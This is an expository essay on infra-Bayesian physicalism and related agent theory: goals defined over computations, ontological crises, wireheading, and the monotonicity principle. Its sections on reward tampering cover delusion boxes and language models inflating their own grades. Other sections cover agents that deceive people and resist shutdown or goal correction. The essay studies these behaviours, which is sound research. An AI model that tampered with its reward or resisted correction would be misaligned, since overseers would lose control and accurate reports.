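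The chosen theory doesn't have to be true or fundamental for this method to work. A hypothesis about quantum fields can still imply that the physical world depends on the output of a classical simulation, for example because the path of a falling stone reveals what the simulation would output. It is harder to say whether a definition still works after physicists replace the theory behind it.

Unlike the rules of the Game of Life, a theory of physics usually leaves some things open. If it gives no probabilities for them, the agent can have Knightian uncertainty about them, and nature's moves can fill the gaps as they did for the weather. Kosoy and Appel did not know how to handle a stochastic theory, which does give probabilities, and left this as an open problem.

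For example, suppose that under the theory, a certain reaction produces a diamond one time in ten. A program that simulates the reaction outputs the probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. A universe that runs this program determines those two numbers, but not whether a diamond appeared. If we admit every outcome with positive probability, the minimum loss comes from the history with the diamond, so the agent treats a 10% chance as a success. If we admit neither outcome, even a reaction that did produce a diamond counts as a failure. We could instead make the outcome one of nature's moves and use it as an input to the program. That records what happened, but then the theory's probabilities don't affect which histories are lawful. A world where the reaction succeeds in all of a thousand trials would fit the theory as well as one where it succeeds in about a hundred of them.

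This gap is broad because the best current theories of physics make probabilistic predictions. Kosoy and Appel later listed the extension to stochastic theories among the problems where the direction is mostly clear but the formal work is not yet done.

### A theory of people

Kosoy and Appel think that human preferences are similar to a preference for diamonds, but with a "theory of people" replacing the theory of physics. Its states would be things such as moods, memories and friendships instead of positions and velocities, and its transition rule would describe how people respond to events and to each other.

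The simplest version replaces the agent's program G with somebody else's in the definition of an experienced life. If that program is Alice's, the loss depends on Alice's experiences and not on the agent's own. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* does this for Wigner's friend, whose loss depends only on what Wigner observes.

Some goals can't be expressed using a separate program for each person. Suppose we want Alice and Bob to be friends, and the loss depends on one program for each of them. One computer could run Alice on an input in which a convincing imitation of Bob visits her, while another runs Bob with an imitation of Alice. Both programs would get the right inputs even though Alice and Bob had never met. The alternative Kosoy described to Filan is to treat society as a single computation that includes people and their interactions. A single transition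 rule for both would have to produce Bob's words from Bob's state and pass them to Alice, which excludes the imitations.

Nobody has written down such a rule. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lists translating ordinary loss functions as a limitation of the whole theory, and the translation is hardest here. A theory of people would leave a lot open, because what people do also depends on things outside the theory, such as their health and the weather. Its predictions would mostly be probabilities (an insulted friend will probably forgive), so it would run into the same unsolved problem as stochastic physics. The theory also differs from one person's brain to another's, so two people who both say they value friendship may have different loss functions for that reason alone.

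## Keeping a goal fixed when the theory of physics changes

An agent's designers state its goal in terms of one theory of the world, and the agent may later find a better theory in which those terms don't appear. Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An ontology is the set of things and states that a model of the world contains. His example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how the atoms move. If the agent then adopts a quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not include them at all. The agent can't tell which states of the new model it wants, so it can't plan.

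An agent that only wants reward from a sensor never has this problem, because it has the same sensor under every theory. De Blanc rejects this solution because the designers care about the temperature itself, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) comes close to the sensor approach. It models an agent that revises its causal model of the world as it acts. Utility is a variable in this causal model, and the agent can presumably observe it after every action, although the results don't depend on this. Treating utility as an observable variable keeps the goal fixed, but it doesn't help with goals about things the agent can't observe.

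### Translating a goal from one model to another

De Blanc's own method is to translate the goal. The old model and the new one each have a finite number of hidden states. An action moves the model from one state to another with certain probabilities, and each state determines the probabilities of what the agent's sensors show. De Blanc looks for a map φ from new states to old ones. The map can be uncertain, so φ(s | s′) is the probability that the new state s′ corresponds to the old state s. The new utility is an average of old utilities:

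$$U'(s') = \sum_s \varphi(s \mid s')\,U(s)$$

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map ψ in the opposite direction and requires that each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one could translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. A good pair of maps makes this detour as accurate as possible in both directions, and also makes the two models agree about the sensors. Let T₀ᵃ and T₁ᵃ be the transition probabilities for action a in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ the sensor probabilities. The maps should minimize

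$$\sum_a \left[ D(T_1^a \,\|\, \psi T_0^a \varphi) + D(T_0^a \,\|\, \varphi T_1^a \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \varphi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi),$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

For example, suppose an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them step by step. This was the best result of ten runs:

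| Square in the new model | Corresponding square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore stand in square 5, as one would expect. If its goal had been to stand in square 2, it would now assign a utility of 1 to square 2 and about 0.5 to square 3, a result that is harder to judge. The maps are also fairly rough. A step to the right from square 3 leads to square 4, but predicting that step by way of the old model gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 a probability of 0.5. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It requires both models to have the same sensors and motors, and it takes too much computation when the models are large.

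### A map for every hypothesis

In de Blanc's example, the crisis comes when the agent replaces its model of the world. A physicalist agent has the problem before it has learned anything, because it averages its loss over hypotheses that each have their own set Φ of physical states. A loss function defined on arrangements of atoms has no value for a configuration of quantum fields, so the agent can't calculate the average.

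One solution is to give every hypothesis a map ν from Φ to Φ₀, the vocabulary of the goal, such as the number and colour of the paperclips. Kosoy and Appel reject this in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* because ν is essentially a bridge rule that translates physics into paperclips instead of pixels, and it brings back the problem of the towel on the camera.

Suppose it takes 10,000 bits to define "paperclip" in terms of quantum fields. Normally, a hypothesis on which the laws of physics depend on paperclips would have to include this definition, so it would start with almost no weight. But if every hypothesis has to include ν, the ordinary ones contain the definition too. It then takes perhaps ten more bits to add that the fine-structure constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. This hypothesis has about a thousandth of the weight of ordinary physics, so an agent about to paint its last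 paperclip red would have to take it seriously.

In Kosoy and Appel's other objection, the inhabitants of a hypothetical universe want to influence the agent. They could write a description of our universe, in terms of paperclips, into an easily specified part of their own. The map ν for their universe would only have to read this description, so it could be much shorter than the map for ours. The agent might then conclude that the paperclips it cares about are the ones in the description, which the inhabitants can change.

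Both objections assume that the map adds to the length of the hypothesis. De Blanc's φ doesn't, because a fixed procedure calculates it from the two models. A physicalist agent can't use his procedure as it stands, since it compares predictions about sensors and motors, which physicalist hypotheses don't mention. But some other fixed procedure might work, so the case against maps is inconclusive.

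### Hidden rewards

Kosoy has also proposed a solution for Cartesian agents, which *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls hidden rewards. The designers first specify an ontology, consisting of:

- a set S₀ of states, and a set of permitted probability distributions for the first state;
- the observation that the agent makes in each state;
- for each state and action, a set of permitted distributions for the next state.

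The reward is a function r of the state in S₀ and the action. Because the ontology uses sets of distributions, it can leave most of the world unspecified. For an agent that wants to reduce malaria, a state in S₀ might consist of the numbers of reported and unreported cases, and the ontology might allow these numbers to change in any way.

A hypothesis has its own, more detailed set S of states, which might include mosquitoes and rainfall, with exact probabilities for how they change. It also has a map λ from S to S₀, which gives the numbers of cases in each detailed state. A state s and its translation λ(s) must produce the same observation, and the translated states must change only in ways that the ontology permits. The reward for taking action a in state s is then r(λ(s), a). Every hypothesis again needs a map, which takes the same extra bits to specify as ν, although a Cartesian agent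 needs bridge rules anyway.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* leaves open when an agent can learn to do well on a reward it can't observe. Kosoy's earlier *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) gives an example where this is impossible. The agent sees the same thing whatever it does, so no experiment can show which of two hypotheses is true, and the best action is different under each.

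An ontology can also restrict what the agent can believe. If S₀ has no state in which the clinics report more cases than the district has people, no hypothesis can account for such a report, even if the agent receives one. Kosoy prefers "undogmatic" ontologies, which are compatible with every way the agent's observations could depend on its actions. Examples exist, some with only finitely many states, but there is no general account of which undogmatic ontologies also allow the agent to learn.

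The 2019 work identifies a state of the world with the probabilities of everything the agent would see under each plan it could follow from then on. Any theory that makes predictions provides these probabilities, so a reward that depends only on them has a value under every theory and doesn't need to be translated. Kosoy proved that if such a reward is continuous, and the reward of a lottery between states is the average of their rewards, the agent can perform an experiment that estimates the reward correctly on average. The experiment may be destructive. In one example, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them.

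De Blanc's method may not produce rewards of this kind. If the agent can't distinguish a state from a coin toss between two others, that state's reward must be the average of the other two states' rewards. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's maps would guarantee this.

Rewards of this kind also can't depend on anything that doesn't affect what the agent could observe. Suppose a bodyguard robot can save its client only by blocking a bullet with its own body. The robot will see nothing after it is destroyed, whether or not the client survives, so the reward is the same either way.

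### One goal under classical and quantum physics

Infra-Bayesian physicalism needs no map from physical states, because every hypothesis has the same programs. Suppose that de Blanc's agent has to keep a room at 21 degrees. We can follow this goal through the change of theory:

1. The designers write a program K that starts with the room at 21 degrees and simulates the next minute by classical physics. It outputs 1 if the air by the door ends up warmer than the air by the window, and 0 if not. The loss is 0 if the universe runs K and 1 if it doesn't.
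2. Under the classical hypothesis, a physical state is a history of all the atoms. If the room is at 21 degrees, then K's output determines whether the air by the door ends up warmer. The universe therefore runs K, and the loss is 0. If the room is cold, nothing depends on K, and the loss is 1.
3. Under the quantum hypothesis, a physical state is a list of results for every possible measurement. (When Kosoy and Appel published the theory, they didn't yet know how to express quantum physics in it.) What happens in the room at 21 degrees now depends on a different program, Q, which simulates it by quantum physics.
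4. The loss function is the same as before. To evaluate it, the agent has to work out whether a universe that runs Q also runs K.

The answer depends on what the agent believes about the two programs. Suppose the air by the door ends up warmer, so Q outputs 1. In the table, the first digit is Q's output and the second is K's.

| The agent's belief about Q and K | Computational universes that fit what happened | Does the universe run K? | Loss |
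|---|---|---|---|
| They have the same output | 11 | Yes | 0 |
| It has no idea how they are related | 10 and 11 | Not in the worst case | 1 |

So the agent still needs a translation between the theories, but the translation is now a mathematical relation between two programs. It adds nothing to the length of a physical hypothesis, and the agent can look for evidence of it by running both programs on a computer. Learning the relation may take a lot of work, because the agent starts out ignorant about programs. Until then, the agent will count a warm room as a failure under the quantum hypothesis.

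The agent avoids this work if the new theory only adds detail to the old one, since a more detailed physical state never raises the loss. So an agent that learns its furniture is made of atoms won't find that it has stopped achieving its goals. Quantum physics, however, contradicts classical physics about the atoms themselves, so it does more than add detail.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* asked Kosoy how the physical states help with ontology identification, the problem of finding, in the agent's own model of the world, the things a goal refers to. Kosoy replied that they aren't supposed to. The theory solves the problem by taking the pairs (y, α) as the correct ontology, and there are then ways to translate other ontologies into it. Kosoy added that one might be able to reformulate the theory without physical states, but not without the bridge transform. This is a fair answer,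 because the agent never has to search its physics for a warm room. But the designers still have to write K, and the agent still has to discover how K relates to Q.

### When the program fits nothing, or several things

The goal still works after the change because K outputs only which side of the room is warmer, which is the same under both theories. Suppose the designers had instead used a program K* that outputs the exact position and speed of every atom. Under quantum physics, atoms don't have exact positions and speeds at the same time. The room may still determine some facts about K*'s output, such as which side is warmer, but never the whole output. If the loss is 0 only when the universe runs K* in full, then heating the room doesn't change the loss.

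De Blanc's crisis now recurs in a different form. The loss is still well defined, but under the quantum hypothesis it is 1 whether the room is warm or cold. If the agent gives quantum physics a probability of 0.999 and classical physics 0.001, heating the room lowers its expected loss from 1 to 0.999. The agent will therefore choose between heaters as if the world were classical. If it could build a computer large enough to run K*, it would do much better, because running K* would bring the loss to 0 under both theories even if the room stayed cold.

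A program may also fit several things equally well. If some hard, clear stones were not made of carbon, for example, a classical definition of "diamond" could fit them as well as real diamonds. The universe would run the same classical program for both kinds of stone, so the agent would make whichever was easier to make, even if the designers would have wanted only one.

Filan asked Kosoy about a person who wants chairs if the world is classical but sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy answered that a physicalist agent can't really have this preference. The agent's goal stays fixed because it is defined independently of physics, and for the same reason its designers can't make the goal depend on what physicists discover about fundamental physics.

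Even when the goal survives, a new theory can change which risks are worth taking. Suppose a switch has a 1% chance of turning on the heater in a cold room. Under classical physics, the universe runs K with probability 0.01, so the expected loss is 0.99. Now suppose that the switch is a quantum device, and that the agent knows that K and Q agree. The heater is then on in one branch and off in another. We can use the same calculation as for the agent in *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that measures a quantum bit. The quantum states for K's two possible outputs differ only in the branch with the heater on, so their inner product is 0.99, and the probability that K doesn't run is at most

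$$1 - \sqrt{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 0.86.$$

After the agent learns quantum physics, using the switch lowers its expected loss by at least 0.14 instead of 0.01. The agent would give up about fourteen times as much for the gamble, even though its loss function is the same.

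## Tampering with the reward signal

An agent that gets its reward through a sensor can keep its goal through every change in physics, because the sensor stays the same. But it can get a perfect reward by taking control of the sensor. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of an agent that gets a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one changes its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward.

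In reward hacking, an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, describe wireheading as the kind in which the agent interferes with the measurement itself, whereas most reward hacking exploits a measurement that works as designed but captures the task badly. According to Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can tamper with the program that calculates its reward, for example by sending itself a fake software update, or with the information that program receives, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

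### Why a reward maximizer tampers

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model the second kind of tampering with a "delusion box". Every observation passes through the box on its way to the agent, and the agent can program the box to change observations however it likes. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Let P be the probability, according to the agent, that its world contains such a box, and let r̄ be the reward it expects in a world with a box if it leaves the box alone. Programming the box to show a reward of 1 is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get a perfect reward in every world without a box. Tampering is therefore better once

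$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.9, the threshold is about 0.91. An agent that is 95% sure of the box expects at least 0.95 from using it and at most 0.905 from honest work. The argument assumes the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

Giving the agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't prevent tampering if the agent judges the goal by its observations. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent will program the box to show it whatever would count as success. Of the four agents they compare, only the knowledge-seeking agent doesn't use the box constantly, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

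A tampering agent can still lose its reward if somebody changes its code. Ring and Orseau find that, in a simplified case, a reward maximizer with a delusion box has the same best policy as an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that an agent already has a reason to deceive people and avoid being switched off if it expects to be able to tamper one day.

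Africa and Ting prove a simpler result. Suppose some tampering action always produces a reward of 1, while honest actions produce at most r on average, with r below 1. Tampering then beats any honest action by at least 1 − r, however much the agent values the future. An honest action gives up at least that much immediately, and the agent can't make up the difference later because no reward exceeds 1.

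They also trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using each model's grade for its own work as its reward. When Llama wrote summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy was only about 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when the reward was an external score. Some of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, since self-assigned grades on summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.55 even when they had no effect on the reward. The gap was about 0.92 when they determined the reward.

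These arguments concern what a reward favours, which isn't always what a trained agent learns to do. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, rewarding them for finishing and for relieving artificial "needs" that grew over time. Relief could earn at most 0.75 per attempt, so on every layout tested, some way of finishing the task gave more reward than any way of abandoning it. Metoyer then added an action that reset the needs. Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. The best policy would have used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal. The agents that failed chose actions almost at random, so they hadn't learned a clever way to cheat. With a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, agents learned the task in every run.

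### The same choice with a loss over computations

Kosoy and Appel have no theorem about tampering, but their definitions are enough to work out a simple case. Let P now be a program that simulates a year in which a certain user's life goes well, with an output so detailed that nobody could write it down without running the program. The computational agent has a loss of 0 if the universe runs P and 1 if it doesn't. The sensory agent's loss is 0 if a sensor reports that the user is doing well and 1 if it doesn't. Each agent has three possible actions:

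| Action | Result | Loss for the sensory agent | Loss for the computational agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help the user | Works with probability 0.9, and the sensor reports the truth | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tamper with the sensor | The reading is perfect, but nobody is better off | 0 | 1 |
| Simulate a happy user in detail | P always runs, but the sensor reports nothing | 1 | 0 |

The sensory agent tampers, but tampering is the worst choice for the computational agent. A sensor that always shows a perfect reading would look the same whatever P's output was, so the reading is no reason to count P as running. But if the help works, what the user says and does during the year depends on P's output.

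Without the third action, the computational agent would help the user, but when that action is available, neither agent does. Once the simulation is running, the computational agent has no further reason to help, because its loss is already 0 and a second run of P would not lower it.

The computational agent also gains nothing by rewriting its loss function, because it judges the rewrite by its current loss function, and a successor satisfied with everything would do nothing for the user. It also has nothing to gain from corrupting its later beliefs, since it evaluates its whole policy in advance and false beliefs don't make P run. Everitt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agents that calculate reward from their beliefs and plan as if their current model of the world will stay in use. But an agent that judges every change by its present goal may also resist its designers' attempts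 to correct that goal.

### Goals about hidden states give the same protection

The computational agent doesn't tamper because its goal isn't about the sensor, and other theories allow such goals too. Bill Hibbard proposed agents whose utility depends on the state of the world in their own model of it. Everitt and Hutter write the value of an action a for such an agent as

$$V_u(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a)\,u(s),$$

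where B(s | a) is the probability that a leads to state s, and u(s) is that state's utility. The reward signal doesn't appear in the formula. They prove that if u ignores the part of the state that describes the agent's sensors, the agent has no incentive to deceive itself.

An agent of this kind whose utility depended on the user's actual condition would have losses of 0.1, 1 and 1 in the table, so it would help, which is better than the physicalist agent does on this example. But each of its theories of physics needs a map that picks out the user, with the problems such maps bring.

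The condition about sensors is essential because a utility function can be defined on states and still equal whatever the sensor shows in each state. Everitt and Hutter also describe such a function, and an agent with it tampers like any reward maximizer. Physicalist agents need a similar condition. If P simulated the user's sensor instead of the user, the agent could satisfy its goal by running a computer that simulates only a sensor.

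Goals about the world also rely on the agent's beliefs about it. The web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* accepts this, but argues that an inaccurate model will also cause serious failures that are much simpler than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

A different approach keeps the reward signal and makes the agent cautious about what the signal means. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism (2020)* describes an agent with two models of its reward. In one, the reward is the number someone types on a keyboard, and in the other it is how satisfied the operators are. Suppose honest work earns 0.8 per step under both models, and there are 100 steps. Seizing the keyboard earns 1 per step under the keyboard model and 0 under the satisfaction model. An agent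 that tries tampering once, and goes back to work if it fails, gets 100 under the keyboard model and 99 × 0.8 = 79.2 under the satisfaction model. If an agent that maximizes expected reward gives the keyboard model a probability of just 5%, it expects about 80.2 from trying tampering and 80 from working honestly throughout, so it tries. A pessimistic agent compares the worst cases, 79.2 for trying tampering and 80 for honest work, so it never tries.

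Infra-Bayesian agents also plan for the worst case, but only within each hypothesis. If the two models were separate hypotheses, the agent would average them and might run the experiment. So pessimism alone wouldn't reliably protect an infra-Bayesian agent with a sensory reward.

### Is the simulation a success?

Whether the third action succeeds depends on whether computationalism about value is true. If it is, the simulated user is a person having a good year, and switching off the computer would deprive them of it. On this view, an agent that runs the simulation has achieved something worthwhile in an unexpected way, even though it produces no report of the good life. The sensory agent is the one cheating, because its tampering produces only the report.

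If consciousness depends on the physical structure of a brain, as Tononi's theory holds, the simulation may contain no conscious beings. In that case, the third action does no more good than tampering, and the agent will never find out. Its loss is 0 by definition, and no observation of the simulation would raise it.

People who are unsure about computationalism have a reason to prefer helping, since it is good on either view. If they think computationalism about value is true with probability q, they expect a loss of 1 − q from the simulation and 0.1 from helping, so the simulation is better only if q is more than 0.9. A physicalist agent can't weigh the options this way, because its loss function can't distinguish a life on a computer from the same life in a body.

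Even a convinced computationalist could object that the user asked for help and didn't get it, since running a healthy copy of an ill user on a computer doesn't cure the user. The agent's goal was for a good year to happen somewhere, which is easier to achieve than a good year for the person who asked. The agent would have a reason to treat the illness if its loss also rose whenever the universe ran the user's program on a year of illness. But the monotonicity principle in the original theory rules out any loss that rises when an additional computation is run.

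Nobody can yet simulate a person in the required detail, so helping is the only one of the two that an agent could carry out. Simulation becomes a danger when an agent can do it more reliably than it can help, which in the table means a success rate above 90%.

### Selfish physicalist agents

A selfish physicalist agent cares only about the histories it experiences, so its goal again depends on what it receives through its sensors. In the standard setting of an agent and a separate environment, Kosoy and Appel proved that such an agent assigns every policy the same loss as a Cartesian agent. They don't apply this result to wireheading, but the environment can include a delusion box. Therefore, if tampering is the best policy for the Cartesian agent, it is also the best for the selfish physicalist.

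Everitt and Hutter compare wireheading with the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which offers the most pleasant delusions but makes its user useless to the real world. A reward maximizer would enter the machine, unlike an agent with a utility function over states of the world. By the same reasoning, a selfish physicalist agent would also enter.

A physicalist agent can also benefit from a simulation without entering it, which a Cartesian agent cannot do. Suppose the agent's own life will end with a loss of 4 whatever it does, but it has a powerful computer. It runs its source code G again from the first step and feeds G the observations of a complete and pleasant life with a loss of 1. The simulated history is genuine by the fair rule, and Kosoy and Appel's version of a selfish loss counts only the best-off copy. The agent's loss therefore falls from 4 to 1, although its own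 life is no better.

Averaging the loss over all the copies would weaken this incentive but not remove it. One simulation would reduce the average to 2.5, and nine simulations of slightly different pleasant lives, each with a loss of 1, would reduce it to 1.3.

### Mistakes about which computation to value

An agent that never tampers with a sensor can still pursue the wrong goal. If P's only output were whether the user is content, a reliable forecast on a slip of paper would count as running P, as it did for the woman at the concert. The agent could then reach a loss of 0 by making an accurate prediction, which takes much less work than helping the user or simulating a year of the user's life.

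Designers who can't write P themselves might let the agent learn the goal from evidence, but the agent may then tamper with that evidence. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess agent that can either reach a neutral position or lose. The agent thinks losing is probably bad (a value of −1) but gives a probability of one third to its being good (a value of 1). The neutral position has a value of 0 either way. If the agent lost on purpose and set its sensor to show a reward of 1, its rule for learning from rewards would make it certain that losing is good. It therefore expects a value of 1 from losing and prefers that to the neutral position.

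Their remedy forbids any action for which the rewards the agent predicts differ from those implied by its current beliefs about the goal. If the agent forges the signal, it predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but its beliefs about the goal give that reward a probability of only one third, so it may not forge the signal. Losing then has an expected value of ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, and the agent prefers the neutral position. The proof covers an agent that acts only once.

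A physicalist agent that learned its loss function from the user's reports would need a similar safeguard. Otherwise it might forge the reports or change the user to be easier to please. Defining the loss over computations doesn't prevent this, because the tampering happens before the agent has learned which computations to value.

Training is also difficult because reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward after each action, and no instrument directly measures which computations the universe runs. Designers could build a device to estimate this, but it would be another sensor, and an agent trained to maximize its readings would have a reason to take control of it. A physicalist agent instead has to calculate the loss from its own beliefs and use it to plan. Nobody yet knows how to train a system to do this reliably, and Metoyer's experiments show that a standard learning method can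 fail at a task even when the reward favours completing it.

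## The monotonicity principle and what it says about death and copies

According to the monotonicity principle, running more computations never increases the loss as long as the programs' outputs stay the same. This follows from two features of Kosoy and Appel's 2021 theory rather than from a moral assumption. The bridge transform never rules out that a program is running, and the agent plans for the worst case.

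### Any program might be running

In the lamp example, the agent's evidence was compatible with any probability from 0.6 to 1 that the program runs. The bridge transform is one-sided in this way for every hypothesis. It can establish that some computations run, but it can never rule out that a computation runs.

Proposition 2.4 of the theory states this as a property called downward closure. Suppose a contribution in Br(Θ) gives weight to the triple (y, α, x). If we replace α with a smaller set α′ that still contains y, the universe runs more computations than before. According to the proposition, the new contribution also belongs to Br(Θ). (An ultracontribution is also downward closed in another sense, which allows us to reduce the weights. Here we keep the weights and shrink α.)

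The short proof in *infra bayesian physicalism proofs part i* checks the two conditions for membership in the bridge transform. The first, that y belongs to the set, holds for α′ by assumption. For the second, we change y to s(y), discard the weight if s(y) is outside the set, and check that Θ contains what remains. Because α′ is smaller than α, we discard at least as much weight as we did with α. What remains is nowhere larger than a weighting that Θ already contained, so Θ contains it too.

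In the lamp example, one member of the belief put a weight of 0.4 on {0, 1}, where the program doesn't run. Moving that weight to {0} gives a contribution in which the program runs for certain, and the agent must also take this possibility into account.

### What happens to a loss that punishes running a program

An agent that wants the lamp's program not to run has to plan as if the program certainly runs. Cutting the wire between the program and the lamp doesn't help, because the program might still be running somewhere the agent doesn't know of. If the agent's loss is 1 when the program runs and 0 when it doesn't, the agent behaves as if its loss were always 1, so it wouldn't give up anything to cut the wire.

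Proposition 3.1 extends this to every loss function. For any loss L, define

$$L^{\max}(y,\alpha) = \max_{y \in \alpha' \subseteq \alpha} L(y,\alpha').$$

This is the largest loss the agent could have if the universe runs everything that α records, and possibly more. L^max always obeys the monotonicity principle, because a larger α only adds sets to the maximum. The proposition states that Λ(L) = Λ(L^max) for every downward-closed belief Λ. The proof has two steps:

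1. L is never larger than L^max, since α is itself one of the sets α′. So Λ(L) ≤ Λ(L^max).
2. Take the contribution in Λ with the largest expected value of L^max. Move the weight on each pair (y, α) to the pair (y, α′) where L is largest. By downward closure, the result still belongs to Λ. Its expected value of L is Λ(L^max), so Λ(L) ≥ Λ(L^max).

Designers can therefore write a loss that punishes running a program, but taking the worst case replaces it with L^max. Kosoy and Appel concluded that one might as well require a monotone loss from the start.

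### Why Kosoy and Appel wanted a one-sided answer

An agent should be able to adopt a more detailed description of the world without contradicting what it believed before. For example, a sealed box might weigh two kilograms whatever a certain program outputs. One hypothesis describes only the weight, and a second adds that a chip inside the box displays the program's output. Both are correct about the weight, but the program certainly runs under the second, while nothing in the first depends on the program's output.

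Under the bridge transform, the first hypothesis doesn't settle whether the program runs, so the second only narrows the possibilities. If the first had implied that the program doesn't run, the second would contradict it. Kosoy and Appel prove in Proposition 2.10 that a coarser description always allows whatever a finer one allows.

Kosoy told Filan that this refinement has no natural end. We can describe the world in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, but no description is detailed enough to rule out something smaller that encodes a great many suffering people.

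Letting the agent conclude that a program isn't running directly conflicts with ensuring that more detail only ever narrows its beliefs. Kosoy and Appel chose the second because they expect learning to depend on it, although they haven't shown that it does.

### A red room and a green room

Kosoy has illustrated the principle with a selfish agent that can have only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. It has no memory, so it can't experience going from one to the other. The universe may run the agent's program on the red room, on the green room, on both or on neither. (This leaves out partial realization.) The principle then amounts to four inequalities:

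$$L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{red}), \qquad L(\text{neither}) \ge L(\text{green}),$$
$$L(\text{red}) \ge L(\text{both}), \qquad L(\text{green}) \ge L(\text{both}).$$

The first column of losses below satisfies all four. The second belongs to an agent that likes the green room but hates the red one. Proposition 3.1 turns the second column into the third.

| The universe runs the agent in | A loss that obeys the principle | An agent that hates red | Its L^max |
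|---|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| The red room | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| The green room | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Both rooms | 2 | 7 | 7 |

The principle doesn't determine how much an extra experience is worth. Given the other numbers in the first column, the loss for both rooms could be 3 or any lower number. Kosoy and Appel's recipe for translating ordinary goals takes the smaller of the two single-room losses, which is 3. Adding the benefits of the two rooms would instead give a loss of 10 − 4 − 7 = −1. Kosoy prefers the minimum because it seems less extreme. It gives the second copy no value, which is the least the principle allows.

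The agent that hates red breaks two of the inequalities. It would rather be in neither room than in the red one, and it would rather be in the green room alone than in both. Under its L^max, being in the green room still lowers the loss by 2, but being in the red room no longer changes it.

Suppose somebody offers to run this agent in the green room on condition that it also runs in the red one. The agent should refuse by its original loss, because accepting would raise that loss from 5 to 7. But it accepts, because it evaluates a refusal by the worst case, in which it runs in the red room anyway, for a loss of 9.

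### Death, copies and bad worlds

If a selfish agent lives into the afternoon instead of dying at noon, the universe runs everything it would have run had the agent died, and more. Dying at noon must therefore be at least as bad as the worst afternoon the agent could have had. If that worst afternoon has a loss of 9, death has a loss of at least 9, even if the agent knows that its actual afternoon would have a loss of 8. The agent therefore never prefers to die, however much pain lies ahead.

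Switching off a selfish agent ends the runs of its program, so Kosoy and Appel warn that the principle makes it harder to get such an agent to accept shutdown. Designers could still get it to comply by assigning a loss of 0 to every life in which it agrees to a shutdown request, whatever comes afterwards. But the agent would then also have a reason to provoke the request, and if the switch failed, it wouldn't care what it did next. The problem is smaller for an agent whose goal is Alice's happiness, because its loss function gives its own program no special value. It can accept shutdown if that is better for Alice.

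Extra copies of a selfish agent can never increase its loss. Exact copies count only once, but the rule also applies to copies with different experiences. If an agent has a pleasant life and someone makes ninety-nine copies of it and mistreats each in a different way, the agent has no reason to object.

For an agent that cares about other people, the counterpart of its own death is the destruction of everything that matters to it, and no outcome can be worse. For example, starting a simulation of a world where everybody is in constant pain can't increase the agent's loss if the simulation never affects anything else. The loss can still depend on what the programs output, but Kosoy doubts that this makes much difference.

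Human preferences seem different. Some patients with incurable pain ask to die. Some couples decide not to conceive a child who would live for a few agonizing weeks, and almost anyone would tell the engineer not to start the simulation. These people need not be confused about the facts. They think some lives and some worlds are worse than nothing, and a monotone loss function cannot express this.

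### Four responses

About a year after the theory came out, Kosoy reviewed it and called its apparent conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to it. Every solution Kosoy knew of still required accepting something philosophically strange. Kosoy and Appel had suggested four responses in 2021, listed roughly in order of plausibility.

They first suggested that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans are not perfect physicalists. Our ancestors could survive without being physicalists, and people took many centuries to stop regarding the human mind as metaphysically special. If this is right, a theory of human values would have to describe Cartesian agents living in a physicalist universe. It might need an extra component that predicts which of several copies a person will turn out to be, a question that has no meaning for a physicalist agent.

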